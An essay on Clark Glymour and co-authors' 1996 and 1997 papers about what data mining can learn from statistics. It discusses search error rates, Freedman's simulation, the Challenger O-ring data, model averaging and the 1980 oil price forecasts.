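# Clark Glymour on statistics and data mining: the papers of 1996 and 1997

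## The two papers and the kind of data they were about

Data mining is the automated search of existing databases for patterns, rules or models. It emerged around 1990 from work in both computer science and statistics, and many statisticians distrusted it. In 1996 and 1997 the American philosopher Clark Glymour and three co-authors, two of them statisticians, published two articles on what the new field could learn from statistics. *Statistical Inference and Data Mining* (Glymour, Madigan and colleagues, 1996) appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists in all fields. *Statistical Themes and Lessons for Data Mining* (Glymour, Madigan and colleagues, 1997) was written for specialists and appeared in the first volume of the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*.

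The advice is nearly the same in both papers. A search through a database makes errors at a rate that ordinary statistical tests do not measure. Reporting only one fitted model leaves out most of the uncertainty about the answer. A pattern that predicts well may still mislead anyone who wants to know what an action would cause.

### The authors

Glymour held chairs at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, San Diego. He had written *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), a book on inferring causes from statistical data, with Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, and had worked on the TETRAD programs, which search a data set for the causal structures that could have produced it. Both papers cite the book for its methods of predicting the effects of interventions and of testing search procedures on simulated data. David Madigan, a statistician at the University of Washington,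 had published work on averaging the predictions of several models. Daryl Pregibon headed statistics research at AT&T Laboratories. Padhraic Smyth, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, had come from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Neither paper states who wrote which parts. The citations give some hints, but not enough to credit any one claim to Glymour alone. The passages on causes draw on Glymour's book, those on model averaging draw on Madigan's work, and the remarks on biased samples resemble a chapter that Pregibon wrote with John Elder.

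The journal received the 1997 manuscript in June 1996 and accepted a revised version on 28 October, just before the magazine article appeared in November. So the longer paper was not prompted by readers' responses to the shorter one.

### Data mining and the charge of dredging

In *The KDD Process for Extracting Useful Knowledge from Volumes of Data*, a survey in the same issue of the *Communications*, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996) reported that databases of a billion records were becoming common in astronomy, and that a medical database could hold hundreds of fields for each patient. Checkout registers and credit card terminals produced more records every day. No person could read them all, so programs had to search them. According to the survey, such a program combines a type of model (such as a decision tree or a linear equation), a criterion for preferring one model to another,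 and an algorithm that searches for models that score well on the criterion.

In the mid-1960s, statisticians disparagingly called the unrestrained exploration of data "fishing" or "data dredging". The 1997 paper cites a 1966 article on survey analysis by Selvin and Stuart for the terms. The objection behind them is serious, because classical tests assume that the analyst fixes a hypothesis before seeing the data. An analyst who picks a hypothesis that the data suggest and then tests it on the same data can no longer trust the test's stated error rate. As Fayyad and colleagues conceded, anyone who searches long enough will find patterns that look statistically significant even in randomly generated data. Selvin and Stuart were less critical of the practice than these terms suggest. They thought that survey researchers could seldom state a precise hypothesis without looking at the data.

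The statistician John Tukey led the opposition to the ban on looking at the data before choosing a model. He championed exploratory data analysis, in which the analyst first studies plots and simple summaries. Glymour and colleagues, without citing a particular work, paraphrase him as replying that statisticians had put the cart before the horse and that statistical theory should adapt to scientific practice. Elder and Pregibon describe the dispute more fully in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Discovery in Databases*. One camp feared that hypotheses suggested by the data would be biased. Tukey's camp answered that without pictures and summaries nobody can tell how rich a model the data will support.

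According to Glymour and his colleagues, most statisticians had come to agree with Tukey by 1997. His reply justifies looking at the data, but it doesn't answer the complaint that looking changes the error rates. In the two papers, Glymour and his colleagues accept both that search is unavoidable and that somebody has to account for it. They admit that statistics has little to teach about how to build a search, but they propose using it to judge hypotheses along the way and the results at the end.

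### Some terms

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of a process. A sample is the set of observed cases, taken from a larger collection that may be actual (everyone who caught pneumonia last year) or only potential (all the launches a rocket might make).

An estimator is a rule that takes data and returns a guess at something unknown. Glymour and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include data-mining programs, since the unknown may be a number, a decision tree or a whole causal structure. Different samples can produce different guesses, and the spread of the guesses over all the samples one might have drawn measures the uncertainty. If 10 percent of pneumonia patients die, the share of deaths in random samples of 1,000 patients will typically differ from that figure by about one percentage point, and in samples of 100,000 by about a tenth of a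 point.

A procedure is consistent if its answer converges to the truth as the sample grows without bound. The share of deaths in a random sample of cases is a consistent estimate of a disease's death rate, but the share in a hospital's records is not if the milder cases stay at home. More records then bring the answer closer to the death rate of hospital patients, so a very large database can give a precise but wrong answer.

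A hypothesis test is a more limited kind of rule. Given a hypothesis (that a drug makes no difference, for instance), the test either rejects it or yields no conclusion. The significance level, written alpha, is the probability that the test rejects a true hypothesis. At an alpha of 0.05, tests reject one in twenty true hypotheses on average. Alpha does not measure how often the test fails to reject a false hypothesis. That depends on the test's power, which is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when some alternative holds. The 1996 paper mistakenly defines power as the probability of failing to reject the hypothesis in that case. The 1997 paper omits the definition.

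### Convenience samples and the Challenger

This theory is safest when the analyst knows how the cases got into the sample. Glymour and colleagues start from the claim that in data mining the analyst usually doesn't know this. They write that databases are usually "uncontrolled convenience samples". The cases were recorded because they were available. Nobody drew them at random or set the variables to chosen values as an experimenter would. This is why they call the inference problems of data mining difficult and sometimes impossible.

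Random sampling protects an analyst from selection bias because it chooses the sample without regard to the quantities under study. In a convenience sample, selection may depend heavily on those quantities. Elder and Pregibon imagine a White House press secretary who searches the president's email for opinions on health care reform and finds ten messages in favor for every one against. Dissatisfied people write more letters, so the ratio may reveal very little about opinion in the country, and she could not detect the problem from the messages alone.

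The 1997 paper uses a real case, the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The forecast for launch time was 31°F, while the coldest joints on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. The evening before the launch, people from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued by telephone over whether cold would keep the rings from sealing. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reconstructed the argument in a 1989 article, and Cherry reprints its introduction for statistics students in *Challenger*. In their account, a plot of flights with heat-damaged O-rings played an important part. The coldest of these flights had three damaged rings, the warmest (at 75°F) had two, and those in between had one each. The points formed a U, and participants concluded that the record held no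 evidence of a temperature effect.

The plot left out every flight without damage, on the theory that such flights carried no information about temperature. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident put them back. Of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, three had O-ring damage. Of the four at 63°F or below, all had it. One of those 24 flights has no usable record, because its hardware was lost at sea, as a course handout from Stanford University notes. Among the remaining 23, if temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all fall among the seven damaged is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. (That somewhat overstates the evidence, since the dividing line between cold and warm comes from looking at the results.)

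The omission did so much harm because a plot of damaged flights alone can show only how bad the damage was when it occurred. Showing whether cold makes damage more likely requires comparing damaged flights with undamaged ones. The 1996 paper describes selection bias as a source of associations that have no causal meaning, but in the Challenger plot selection hid an association that was there.

Glymour and colleagues credit Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley with quantifying the risk but do not give their estimate, which was at least a 13 percent probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F. Postponing the launch until it was 60°F would have lowered the estimate to about 2 percent. This supports the 1997 paper's judgment that the launch was at best a risky proposition. The exact number is less reliable than the direction of the effect, because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any flight in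 the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation".

The 1997 paper is less reliable as history. Glymour and colleagues write that the truncated data led to the finding of no relationship and "ultimately, the decision to launch". But the Presidential Commission found that the people who made the decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems. They also did not know that Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F and still opposed the launch after their managers gave way. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, also dispute that the engineers had the full record and failed to plot it. The engineers had asked for the launch temperatures of earlier flights and never received them. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Representation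 and Misrepresentation*, an earlier version of the same argument, their charts the night before the launch gave temperatures for only two previous flights, because nobody had thought temperature relevant enough to collect routinely.

That is hard to reconcile with Dalal and colleagues' account of the plot, but it makes the case a better example of a convenience sample. Leaving points off a plot is a blunder, as Glymour and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone can avoid it. But it is normal for a database to lack the decisive variable because no one foresaw the question. No method of analysis can fix this using the data alone, and the 1997 paper rightly concludes that an analyst needs outside information to learn how the data were selected.

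### Three aims

A supermarket database that holds every sale the shop ever made might not seem to be a sample. Whether it counts as one depends on what the supermarket wants to know, and the 1997 paper distinguishes three aims that data miners tended to confuse.

If the analyst wants a compact description of the database, the objection is sound and selection bias hardly matters. If the analyst wants to predict cases outside the database, such as next year's customers, the records are a sample after all, from a larger and partly future collection, and it matters how next year's customers will differ from the recorded ones. If the aim is to guide policy, the analyst must predict what would happen after an action that nobody took while the data were being collected, such as a change in prices. Even a perfectly random sample of past sales may not be enough for this, because the analyst needs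 to know something about causes.

Glymour and colleagues take their example of confusion from a 1989 medical study that compared babies born to mothers who used cocaine with babies born to mothers who did not. Chasnoff and colleagues, who conducted the study, concluded that helping users to stop early in pregnancy would improve the outcome. This was a claim about policy, but much of their article was an analysis of variance, a technique for comparing groups, which had little to do with that claim. The conclusion did have independent support, though. In the 1997 paper, Glymour and colleagues argue that human judgment is still needed to decide which question to ask, so automation can only partly guide an analysis.

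### Two versions of the same advice

Whole paragraphs on distributions, tests and causal inference appear in both papers with small changes, some of them corrections. A significance level printed as 0.5 in the 1996 magazine paper is 0.05 in the 1997 journal paper, and the date given for the biologist Sewall Wright's introduction of causal graphs changes from 1934 to 1921. The journal paper adds the discussion of dredging, the three aims and most of the worked cases, including the Challenger, a failed forecast of oil prices and a misleading comparison of surgical patients. It omits the neural network that seemed to predict deaths from pneumonia better than the other models, and a worked example in which regression wrongly identifies variables with no influence as causes.

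The 1997 paper closes with five morals:

- Prove that estimation and search procedures are consistent under conditions that real applications can plausibly meet.
- Use uncertainty and reveal it.
- Calibrate the errors of search, for the sake of honesty and because model averaging (weighting the predictions of several models by their probabilities) works best when those errors are known.
- Do not confuse conditioning with intervening.
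- Do not mistake the error probabilities of hypothesis tests for those of search procedures.

The magazine's list has only four items because it joined the last two with "that is", which wrongly treats misreading a test's error rate and confusing conditioning with intervening as one mistake. Conditioning means predicting an outcome among cases where somebody observed a variable to have a certain value. Intervening means setting the variable to that value, which can change the probabilities found in the database. For example, people who carry umbrellas in the morning are more likely to have wet shoes by evening, but handing out umbrellas will not wet anyone's shoes. An analyst can confuse the two even with one hypothesis and unlimited data. Misreading a test's error rate is a mistake about how many hypotheses a program tried, and it does damage even when nobody intends to act on the result.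 The body of the 1996 paper deals with the two errors in separate sections, one on hypothesis testing and one on prediction, so the "that is" was probably an accident of shortening the list.

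## Why a test's error rate is not the error rate of a search

Glymour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that tests every pair in a set of variables for independence. They don't say how many variables, but 20 would form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). Suppose all 20 are independent of one another and the program tests each pair at an alpha of 0.05. On average it will report 9.5 dependencies, all of them false. If the tests were independent, the chance of no false reports would be 0.95^190, or about 1 in 17,000. The tests are not quite independent, since each variable appears in 19 of them, but the average is still 9.5 because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are connected.

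In the 1996 version of the example, which misprints alpha as 0.5, Glymour and colleagues also wrongly claim that alpha would approximately equal the error probability of the search if the sample were much larger than the number of variables. A larger sample does not have this effect, because the threshold for rejection falls as the sample grows. With 100 cases, a correlation must exceed about 0.20 for a test to reject independence at 0.05. With 10,000 cases, it need only exceed 0.02. Chance correlations shrink at the same rate, so 5 percent of them still cross the threshold, and the average number of false rejections stays at 9.5 whatever the sample size. The 1997 paper omits the claim.

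The authors may have been thinking of a different effect. In stepwise regression, a program adds or removes variables in an equation one at a time, testing at each step. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression*, found that the true error rate of a single test can then be very different from alpha, and that this becomes a practical concern once there is more than one variable for every four observations. A large sample restores the error rate of each test but leaves the error rate of the whole search as high as before.

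The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests. Testing each of the 190 pairs at 0.05/190, or about 0.00026, keeps the chance of even one false report at 5 percent or less. But the stricter threshold also reduces power. With 100 cases, a correlation must now reach about 0.36 to be reported, so the program will miss many real but weaker ones.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg had published a less strict method in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The analyst sorts the 190 results from strongest to weakest and looks for the longest list, starting from the top, whose weakest member passes a threshold of 0.05 × (length of list)/190. The result in a list of one must pass the Bonferroni threshold, but the weakest in a list of 20 need only pass about 0.005. For someone who expects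 many real patterns and can tolerate a few false ones, this method is much more suitable than one that guards against any error at all. The 1997 paper does not list Benjamini and Hochberg's article among its references, though it lists one by David Draper from the same volume of the same journal.

### Freedman's simulation

Glymour and colleagues cite a more realistic example of a search, an experiment that the statistician David Freedman published in 1983. Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution (the bell curve). He treated the last column as an outcome and the other 50 as possible explanations, and fitted a regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of those 50 variables. Then he kept only the variables whose weights were significant at the lenient level of 0.25 and fitted a second regression to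 the same 100 rows.

Freedman ran this ten times. The blogger Alexej ran it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox* (2017) and recorded the P-value of each regression. A P-value is the probability, if the tested hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A test rejects the hypothesis when the P-value falls below alpha. The hypothesis here, that none of the variables is connected with the outcome, was true. The P-value averaged 0.50 in the first regression, as expected when the hypothesis is true, but 0.011 in the second, which most journals would accept as significant.

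The second equation fitted the sample less well than the first. R², the share of the outcome's variation that the equation accounts for, fell from 0.50 to 0.31. (Even the 0.50 is not evidence of a real relationship. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, explains that R² on pure noise comes out close to the number of variables divided by the number of observations.) The P-value fell because the second test allows only for the variables still in the equation. On average, 12 or 13 of the 50 noise variables pass the screen. The P-value is calculated as if these were the only variables considered, although they were selected from the 50 because, by chance, they fitted the sample best.

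Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, ran the experiment once and got a more dramatic result. Twenty-one variables passed the screen. In the second regression, 14 of them were significant at 0.05, where about one would be expected by chance, and the whole equation had a P-value of 0.00001. Alexej's averages show that this was an unlucky draw, but a researcher with a single dataset could not tell it from a discovery. The usual diagnostic checks showed nothing wrong. Stepwise regression on the same noise produced an equation with four variables, all significant at 0.05, and an overall P-value of 0.000001.

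Other programs for choosing variables do no better. Bartels (1997), in *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging*, cites Adams, who tested 114 selection strategies on random data. Every strategy that worked stepwise or by goodness of fit produced P-values below 0.01 where the correct value was 0.50.

In *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009) tested how selecting variables affects confidence intervals. They ran stepwise regression on 10,000 tables of noise, each with 40 rows and 20 explanatory variables. A 95 percent interval should contain the true value in 95 samples out of 100, but the intervals for the selected variables contained the true value (zero) only 41.9 percent of the time. The program selected variables at an alpha of 0.15. With an alpha of 0.05 the figure would have been zero, because the program would then select a variable only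 if its interval excluded the true value.

All these designs are difficult cases because they have few observations for each variable. In one simulated dataset on the statistics blog freerangestats.info (2024), stepwise selection raised the false positive rate only from 6 to 8 percent. But even without selection, a 6 percent rate produces several false findings in a long list of candidate variables.

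### Other complaints about P-values

Some problems with P-values arise even when the analyst tests a single hypothesis. A test with a fixed alpha is not consistent, because it keeps rejecting true hypotheses at the same rate however large the sample is. To converge on the truth, the analyst has to lower alpha as the sample grows. Glymour and colleagues complain that textbooks give this advice only vaguely and that hardly anyone follows it. Researchers kept to alphas of 0.05 and 0.01, which came from R. A. Fisher's work on agricultural experiments with 30 to 200 plots.

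In a very large sample, a test will also reject hypotheses that are almost exactly right. A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to matter for most purposes. It would go unnoticed in a sample of 100, but in a sample of a million it lies ten standard errors from zero. Raftery gives the example of a study of the occupations of 113,556 men and their fathers in 16 countries. The sociologists David Grusky and Robert Hauser fitted a model in which the pattern of movement between occupations is the same in every country but the amount differs. The model accounted for 99.7 percent of what a model with no link between fathers and sons had left unexplained. A standard test rejects it with a P-value of about 10^-23 (Raftery prints 10^-120, which doesn't match the test statistic he gives). Grusky and Hauser kept the model anyway, and Raftery thinks they were right.

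Glymour and colleagues also cite James Berger and Thomas Sellke, who showed in 1987 that when a test of a normal mean yields a P-value of exactly 0.05, the tested hypothesis still has a probability of at least 0.30 for any "objective" prior distribution. A rejection at 0.05 therefore does not mean a 5 percent chance of being wrong, though many people read it that way. In a paper that grew out of his presidential address to the Society of Labor Economists, Lang observes that most conventionally trained researchers would do so if they didn't stop to think.

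A prior distribution states how probable the analyst considers each possibility before seeing the data. It is "objective" here if it gives the tested hypothesis and its alternative equal probability and spreads the alternative's share symmetrically around the tested value, never giving more to a distant value than to a nearer one. If the spread is a bell curve, a P-value of 0.05 leaves the tested hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.32. An analyst who instead puts the alternative's whole share on the value observed in the sample can lower this to 0.13, which is still well above 0.05. Searches usually start from worse odds. If only one pair of variables in ten is really dependent, then with the bell curve a P-value of 0.05 leaves independence with a probability of at least 0.81.

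The weak point is the assumption that an exact value, such as a correlation of zero, has an even chance of being true. That is hard to believe for many pairs of variables in a social survey, and the complaint about large samples depends on such hypotheses usually being slightly false. If the question is whether a correlation is positive or negative, Bayesian probabilities and P-values can agree closely, as George Casella and Roger Berger showed in the same 1987 issue of the journal. The two complaints therefore apply to different kinds of hypothesis, and the 1997 paper doesn't separate them.

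### Scores in place of tests

For these reasons Glymour and colleagues often prefer scores to tests. A score is a rule that gives each model a number, so that an analyst can rank many models by how well the data support them. Two popular scores are the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) and the Bayes Information Criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the model with its best-fitting parameter values. The number of parameters is k, the number of cases is n, and the logarithms are natural. Lower scores are better in this form. Adding parameters never worsens the fit, so each formula includes a penalty for them, and in BIC the penalty grows with the sample size. In the study of fathers and sons, the alternative to Grusky and Hauser's model has 16 more parameters and reproduces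 the table exactly. It improves the fit by 150 points but adds 16 × log 113,556, or about 186 points, in penalties. The simpler model's BIC is therefore 36 points lower, which Raftery counts as very strong evidence for it.

A score is consistent if, as the sample grows, the true model almost surely ends up among those with the best scores. BIC is consistent under standard conditions, provided that the true model is among the candidates, and AIC in general is not. The difference shows up in the choice of whether to add one variable. Adding it improves the fit by roughly t², where t is the variable's estimated weight divided by its standard error. Under AIC, the variable enters the model if t² exceeds 2, which happens for a noise variable about 16 percent of the time, however large the sample. Under BIC, t² must exceed log n, where n is the sample size. According to Raftery, that corresponds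 to a P-value of 0.032 with 100 cases and 0.0007 with 100,000. As the sample grows, noise variables therefore enter less and less often, while a real effect still enters once the sample is large enough, because its t² grows in proportion to n. BIC thus gives a specific rule for lowering alpha as the sample grows, which the textbooks had left vague.

Scoring models with AIC or BIC doesn't correct for search, because neither formula includes the number of models the program tried. If the program with 20 unrelated variables used AIC to decide on each of the 190 pairs, it would report about 30 false dependencies on average, three times as many as with tests at 0.05. With BIC it would report about six in a sample of 100 and almost none in a sample of 100,000. Lukacs and colleagues write that a stepwise program using AIC gives results much like stepwise testing. A Bayesian can account for the number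 of candidates by giving each possible dependency a low prior probability, but plain BIC starts every comparison at even odds. Scores therefore handle large samples well but only partly solve the problem of searching many pairs.

### Measuring the errors of a search

Glymour and colleagues offer a more general remedy, which is to measure a search procedure's errors directly. In a Monte Carlo study, the analyst invents a process with a known structure, uses it to generate many artificial datasets, runs the whole search procedure on each, and counts how often the answer is wrong. This works even for procedures too complicated for mathematical analysis, because the analyst needs to know only what went in and what came out. Freedman's experiment is a small example. Glymour and colleagues had the impression that people who proposed search procedures did this "far too rarely".

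In one earlier study of this kind, *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, Flack and Chang (1987) let some of the candidate variables influence the outcome, which is closer to practice than pure noise. In most samples, a large percentage of the selected variables were still noise, especially when there were many candidates relative to the number of observations.

For simple searches, mathematics can sometimes replace simulation. Researchers often look at individual variables only after a test of the whole equation is significant. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) gives a P-value that takes this first step into account. In simulations with 100 cases and 10 noise variables, the corrected P-value kept its stated error rate among the datasets that passed the first test. But each such formula covers one particular search, and it no longer applies if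 the analyst looks at a few plots first.

A serious objection to Monte Carlo studies is that the artificial data may not resemble the real data, even when the simulation gets the sample size and the distributions right. Suppose that 20 of the 190 pairs are really dependent and that the tests detect 80 percent of real dependencies. The program will report 16 true dependencies and 8.5 false ones on average, so about a third of its findings are false. If only two pairs are really dependent, about 85 percent are false, although the program, the alpha and the power are the same. The 1997 paper acknowledges that error probabilities depend on how common the targets of the search are, but how common they are is one of the things the analyst is trying to find out. Simulations can show how bad the errors might be under different assumptions, but not which assumptions hold. Glymour was still working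 on the problem in 2019, when he, Joseph Ramsey and Kun Zhang asked in *The Evaluation of Discovery* how to assess the accuracy of search algorithms in fields where experiments are limited or impossible.

Madigan helped develop a way around the objection by using real data with known answers. In *Interpreting observational studies* (2014), he, Martijn Schuemie and colleagues took three designs from published studies of drug safety and applied them to drugs that nobody believes cause the harm being studied. Any effect they found for these drugs had to be an error. If the P-values had been sound, about 5 percent of the drugs would have shown an effect significant at 0.05. The proportion was much higher, because the patients who took a drug differed in other ways from those who did not. The team then used the spread of these false effects to recalculate P-values for other drugs. When they applied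 the adjustment to published findings with P-values below 0.05, at least 54 percent were no longer significant.

This method catches a kind of error that a simulation's designer didn't think to include. It assumes that the same biases affect the results for the harmless drugs and for the drug under study. It corrects each P-value for bias but not for the number of drugs tried, so a thorough analyst would need both corrections. The method also requires questions with known answers, which are available in drug safety but lacking in many other fields.

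### How much of this can a program do?

The 1997 paper bases its claim that automation "can at best only partially guide" data analysis on cases collected by the statistician David Hand, in which analysts gave the right answer to the wrong question. In a clinical trial, for instance, some patients drop out because of side effects, and somebody has to decide whether the trial is about all patients or only those who can tolerate the drug. Hand called the skill of making such decisions largely an art, and the paper adds that people learn it by experience, "at present at least".

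Recent medical research shows the effect of making analysis easier without improving judgment. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a large American health survey whose data anyone can download. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that linked a single factor in the survey to a single disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in 2024 up to early October, and they suspected that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship) contributed to the increase. When they applied a false discovery correction to 28 reported associations with depression, only 13 remained significant.

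This is the example of the 190 pairs again, except that different people ran the tests and none of them counted the others' tests. It supports the warning about search more clearly than the claim about automation, because a program could have applied the correction. The researchers had also chosen their own questions, and their involvement at that stage did not prevent the error.

Programs have meanwhile begun to choose questions too. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which cites Glymour's 1993 book, concerns AI agents that explore data in search of several hypotheses. Being able to choose questions is different from choosing them well, and the words "at present at least" left room for both to change. One advantage of automation is that the 1997 paper's remedy can be applied to an agent's judgment. Anyone with enough computing time can have an agent analyze a thousand artificial datasets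 from scratch and count how often it goes wrong, which nobody can do with an experienced analyst.

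## Overfitting and the uncertainty that one model hides

When the aim is prediction, testing the chosen model on cases the search did not use is a more direct check on the search than simulation. Analysts usually divide the database at random into a training set, for building models, and a test set, for measuring how well they predict. Without a test set, an analyst may miss overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of the training cases and does worse on new ones.

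*Predicting mortality after coronary artery bypass surgery* gives an example of overfitting. The researchers trained a neural network, a program that passes measurements through layers of weighted sums, on the records of 4,782 patients who had heart surgery in Ontario in 1991. The fully trained network picked up every possible interaction between the variables and predicted poorly for the patients of 1992 and 1993. A regression equation containing all the interactions gave similar predictions and also did poorly, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

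Neither the 1996 nor the 1997 paper contains the word "overfitting". The 1996 paper warns of a different problem, which arises from how the cases happen to be divided between the two sets.

### The pneumonia network

Glymour and colleagues describe a study of hospital patients with pneumonia in which a neural network predicted deaths better than several other methods. The researchers then trained and tested the methods again on other random divisions of the database. On average, the network did about as well as logistic regression, a standard equation for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so its earlier lead was an accident of how the data were first divided.

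The 1996 paper doesn't name the study. It is probably the one that Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) describe in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, since Glymour was one of its 15 authors and the subject and methods match. They had records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, with 46 variables for each, and wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They built eight models from 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom 11 percent had died. For each model, they took the 10 percent of test patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then the top 20 percent, and so on up to 60 percent, and counted how many in each group had died.

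At every level, all eight error rates lay within one percentage point of each other, but the rates were so small that one could still be several times another. Among the roughly 870 patients at the 20 percent level, the network made two errors (0.2 percent). A program that learned if-then rules made about eight, judging by the P-value of 0.06 that Cooper and colleagues give for the difference. Counts this small change easily from one test set to another. When the researchers drew ten more random divisions, the network's error rate averaged 0.4 percent over all 11, or three to four errors. They estimated that reliably comparing logistic regression with another of the models would take at least 27,000 patients, and in some cases more than two million.

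The published results only partly support the 1996 account. Cooper and colleagues re-ran just two methods, the network and a nearest-neighbor program, which predicts from the 400 most similar training patients. Both did worse on the new divisions, apparently because the first test set happened to contain easier cases. But an easy test set helps every method, so it can't explain why one of them led. The network also stayed ahead of the nearest-neighbor program at all six levels. Since the article gives no results for logistic regression on the new divisions, only the 1996 paper supports the claim that logistic regression and the network did equally well on them. Cooper and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the re-runs, that the network's first result was a good guide to how well the method works on this problem.

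A footnote in their article describes a further flaw. Researchers had built the logistic regression for an earlier study, and had picked its candidate variables by testing each one for association with death in all 14,199 patients, including the test patients. A variable that happened to go with death among the test patients was therefore more likely to enter the equation. The network was built without the test patients, so the comparison favors the regression, along with two other models that used the same variables. Data miners now call this leakage. The effect was probably small, because most real predictors would have passed the tests on the training patients alone. But the differences between the models were small too, so leakage may have hidden part of a real lead for the network.

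Caruana, a co-author of the study, later described its outcome quite differently. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), he, Lou and colleagues wrote that neural networks had been the project's most accurate models and had beaten logistic regression on this database by about 0.02 in AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. The table they cite for this has no entry for a network, and they kept the original division of patients for their own comparisons. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues tried 11 models on a different set of patients, and a specially trained network came first. But picking the best of 11 models by their test scores is itself a small search, and it tends to overstate the winner's performance. The case is good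 evidence that a single division of patients gives a noisy test, but it does little to show that the network had no advantage.

### Uncertainty within a model and between models

If several models predict about equally well, an analyst who picks one and reports its margin of error accounts only for the uncertainty within that model, which comes from the limited sample and from chance in the outcome. The margin leaves out the uncertainty between models, which comes from not knowing which one is right. Glymour and colleagues warn that the uncertainty between models is often larger.

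In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is the probability, given the data, that it is the true one. If model i has weight wᵢ and predicts mᵢ with standard deviation sᵢ, the averaged prediction m and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) are:

m = Σ wᵢmᵢ

variance = Σ wᵢsᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

The variance of the averaged prediction is the weighted average of the variances within the models plus the variance of their predictions around the weighted mean, m. Suppose two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 predict 40 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 5. The averaged prediction is 24 + 8 = 32. The variance is 25 within the models and 96 between them, for a total of 121, so the standard deviation is 11. An analyst who used only the first model would have reported 40 with a standard deviation of 5.

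Reporting only the average can also mislead. If each model's predictive distribution is a bell curve, the outcome in this example is about three times as likely to fall within two units of 40 as within two units of 32, because neither model predicts 32. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, recommends showing readers each model's prediction and weight along with the combined result.

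Draper applied the method to the Challenger, using six models of how the chance of O-ring erosion depends on temperature. Five fitted the earlier flights well and gave nearly identical curves over the recorded temperatures, but at 31°F their estimates for a single joint ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. The sixth model, in which temperature has no effect, received a weight of only 0.005. The averaged estimate was 0.88, the same as Dalal and colleagues had obtained from one model, but the lower end of the 90 percent interval fell from 0.5 to 0.33. Disagreement between the models accounted for about 30 percent of the variance.

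Draper's article has a section headed "Overfitting", by which he means searching the data for the best model and then proceeding as if it were known to be correct. The 1997 paper is about overfitting in that sense, though it doesn't use the word. A test set only partly solves this problem, because several models with different implications may all pass.

### The price of oil

The 1997 paper takes its main example of hidden uncertainty from Draper. In 1980, when crude oil cost about $32 a barrel, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast prices up to 2020. They ran ten econometric models under 12 scenarios with different assumptions about supply, demand and growth. In their report, they singled out one scenario as a plausible middle case and warned readers not to treat its figures as a forecast. But they also concluded that the main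 doubt was how fast prices would rise, not whether they would. Governments and companies then invested an estimated $500 billion, expecting a price of about $40 in the mid-1980s, but the average price in 1986 was about $13.

Giving the ten models equal weight in the middle scenario yields a forecast of about $39 for 1986, with 90 percent limits of $27 and $51. These limits reflect only the disagreement between models. They leave out the error in each model's own forecast and the other 11 scenarios, one of which, Draper found, resembled what actually happened. According to Glymour and colleagues, Draper's fuller analysis, which used only information available in 1980, widened the interval to between about $20 and more than $90.

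The actual price lay outside even this interval. Glymour and colleagues concede that statistics cannot make anyone clairvoyant, but they argue that decision makers who understood their uncertainty would have been more cautious. This is less obvious than it sounds, because the fuller analysis lowered the bottom of the range by $7 and raised the top by about $40. It would have shown an investor betting on expensive oil larger possible gains as well as larger possible losses.

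Soon after the collapse, the economist Dermot Gately, who had helped build one of the ten models, reviewed their record in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately 1986). He reports that only three of the ten projected a falling price in the scenario closest to actual economic growth, and each of those three projected less than half of the real fall up to 1985. All ten models assumed that OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, would supply whatever demand other producers left over. In 1986 Saudi Arabia and some of its neighbors raised their output to win a larger share of the market, and the price collapsed. Changing the weights on the models cannot correct an assumption they all share. Draper considered setting aside some probability for "other" possibilities, but saw no way to decide how much or where to put it.

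### Is averaging "bound to improve" prediction?

The 1996 paper states that averaging is "bound to improve" estimates on average when the weights are well calibrated, meaning that models with a weight of 0.6 turn out to be right about 60 percent of the time. The 1997 paper says that averaging is "bound to improve predictive performance, on average" and omits the condition. (A later passage on prediction does ask for the models' prior probabilities to be available.)

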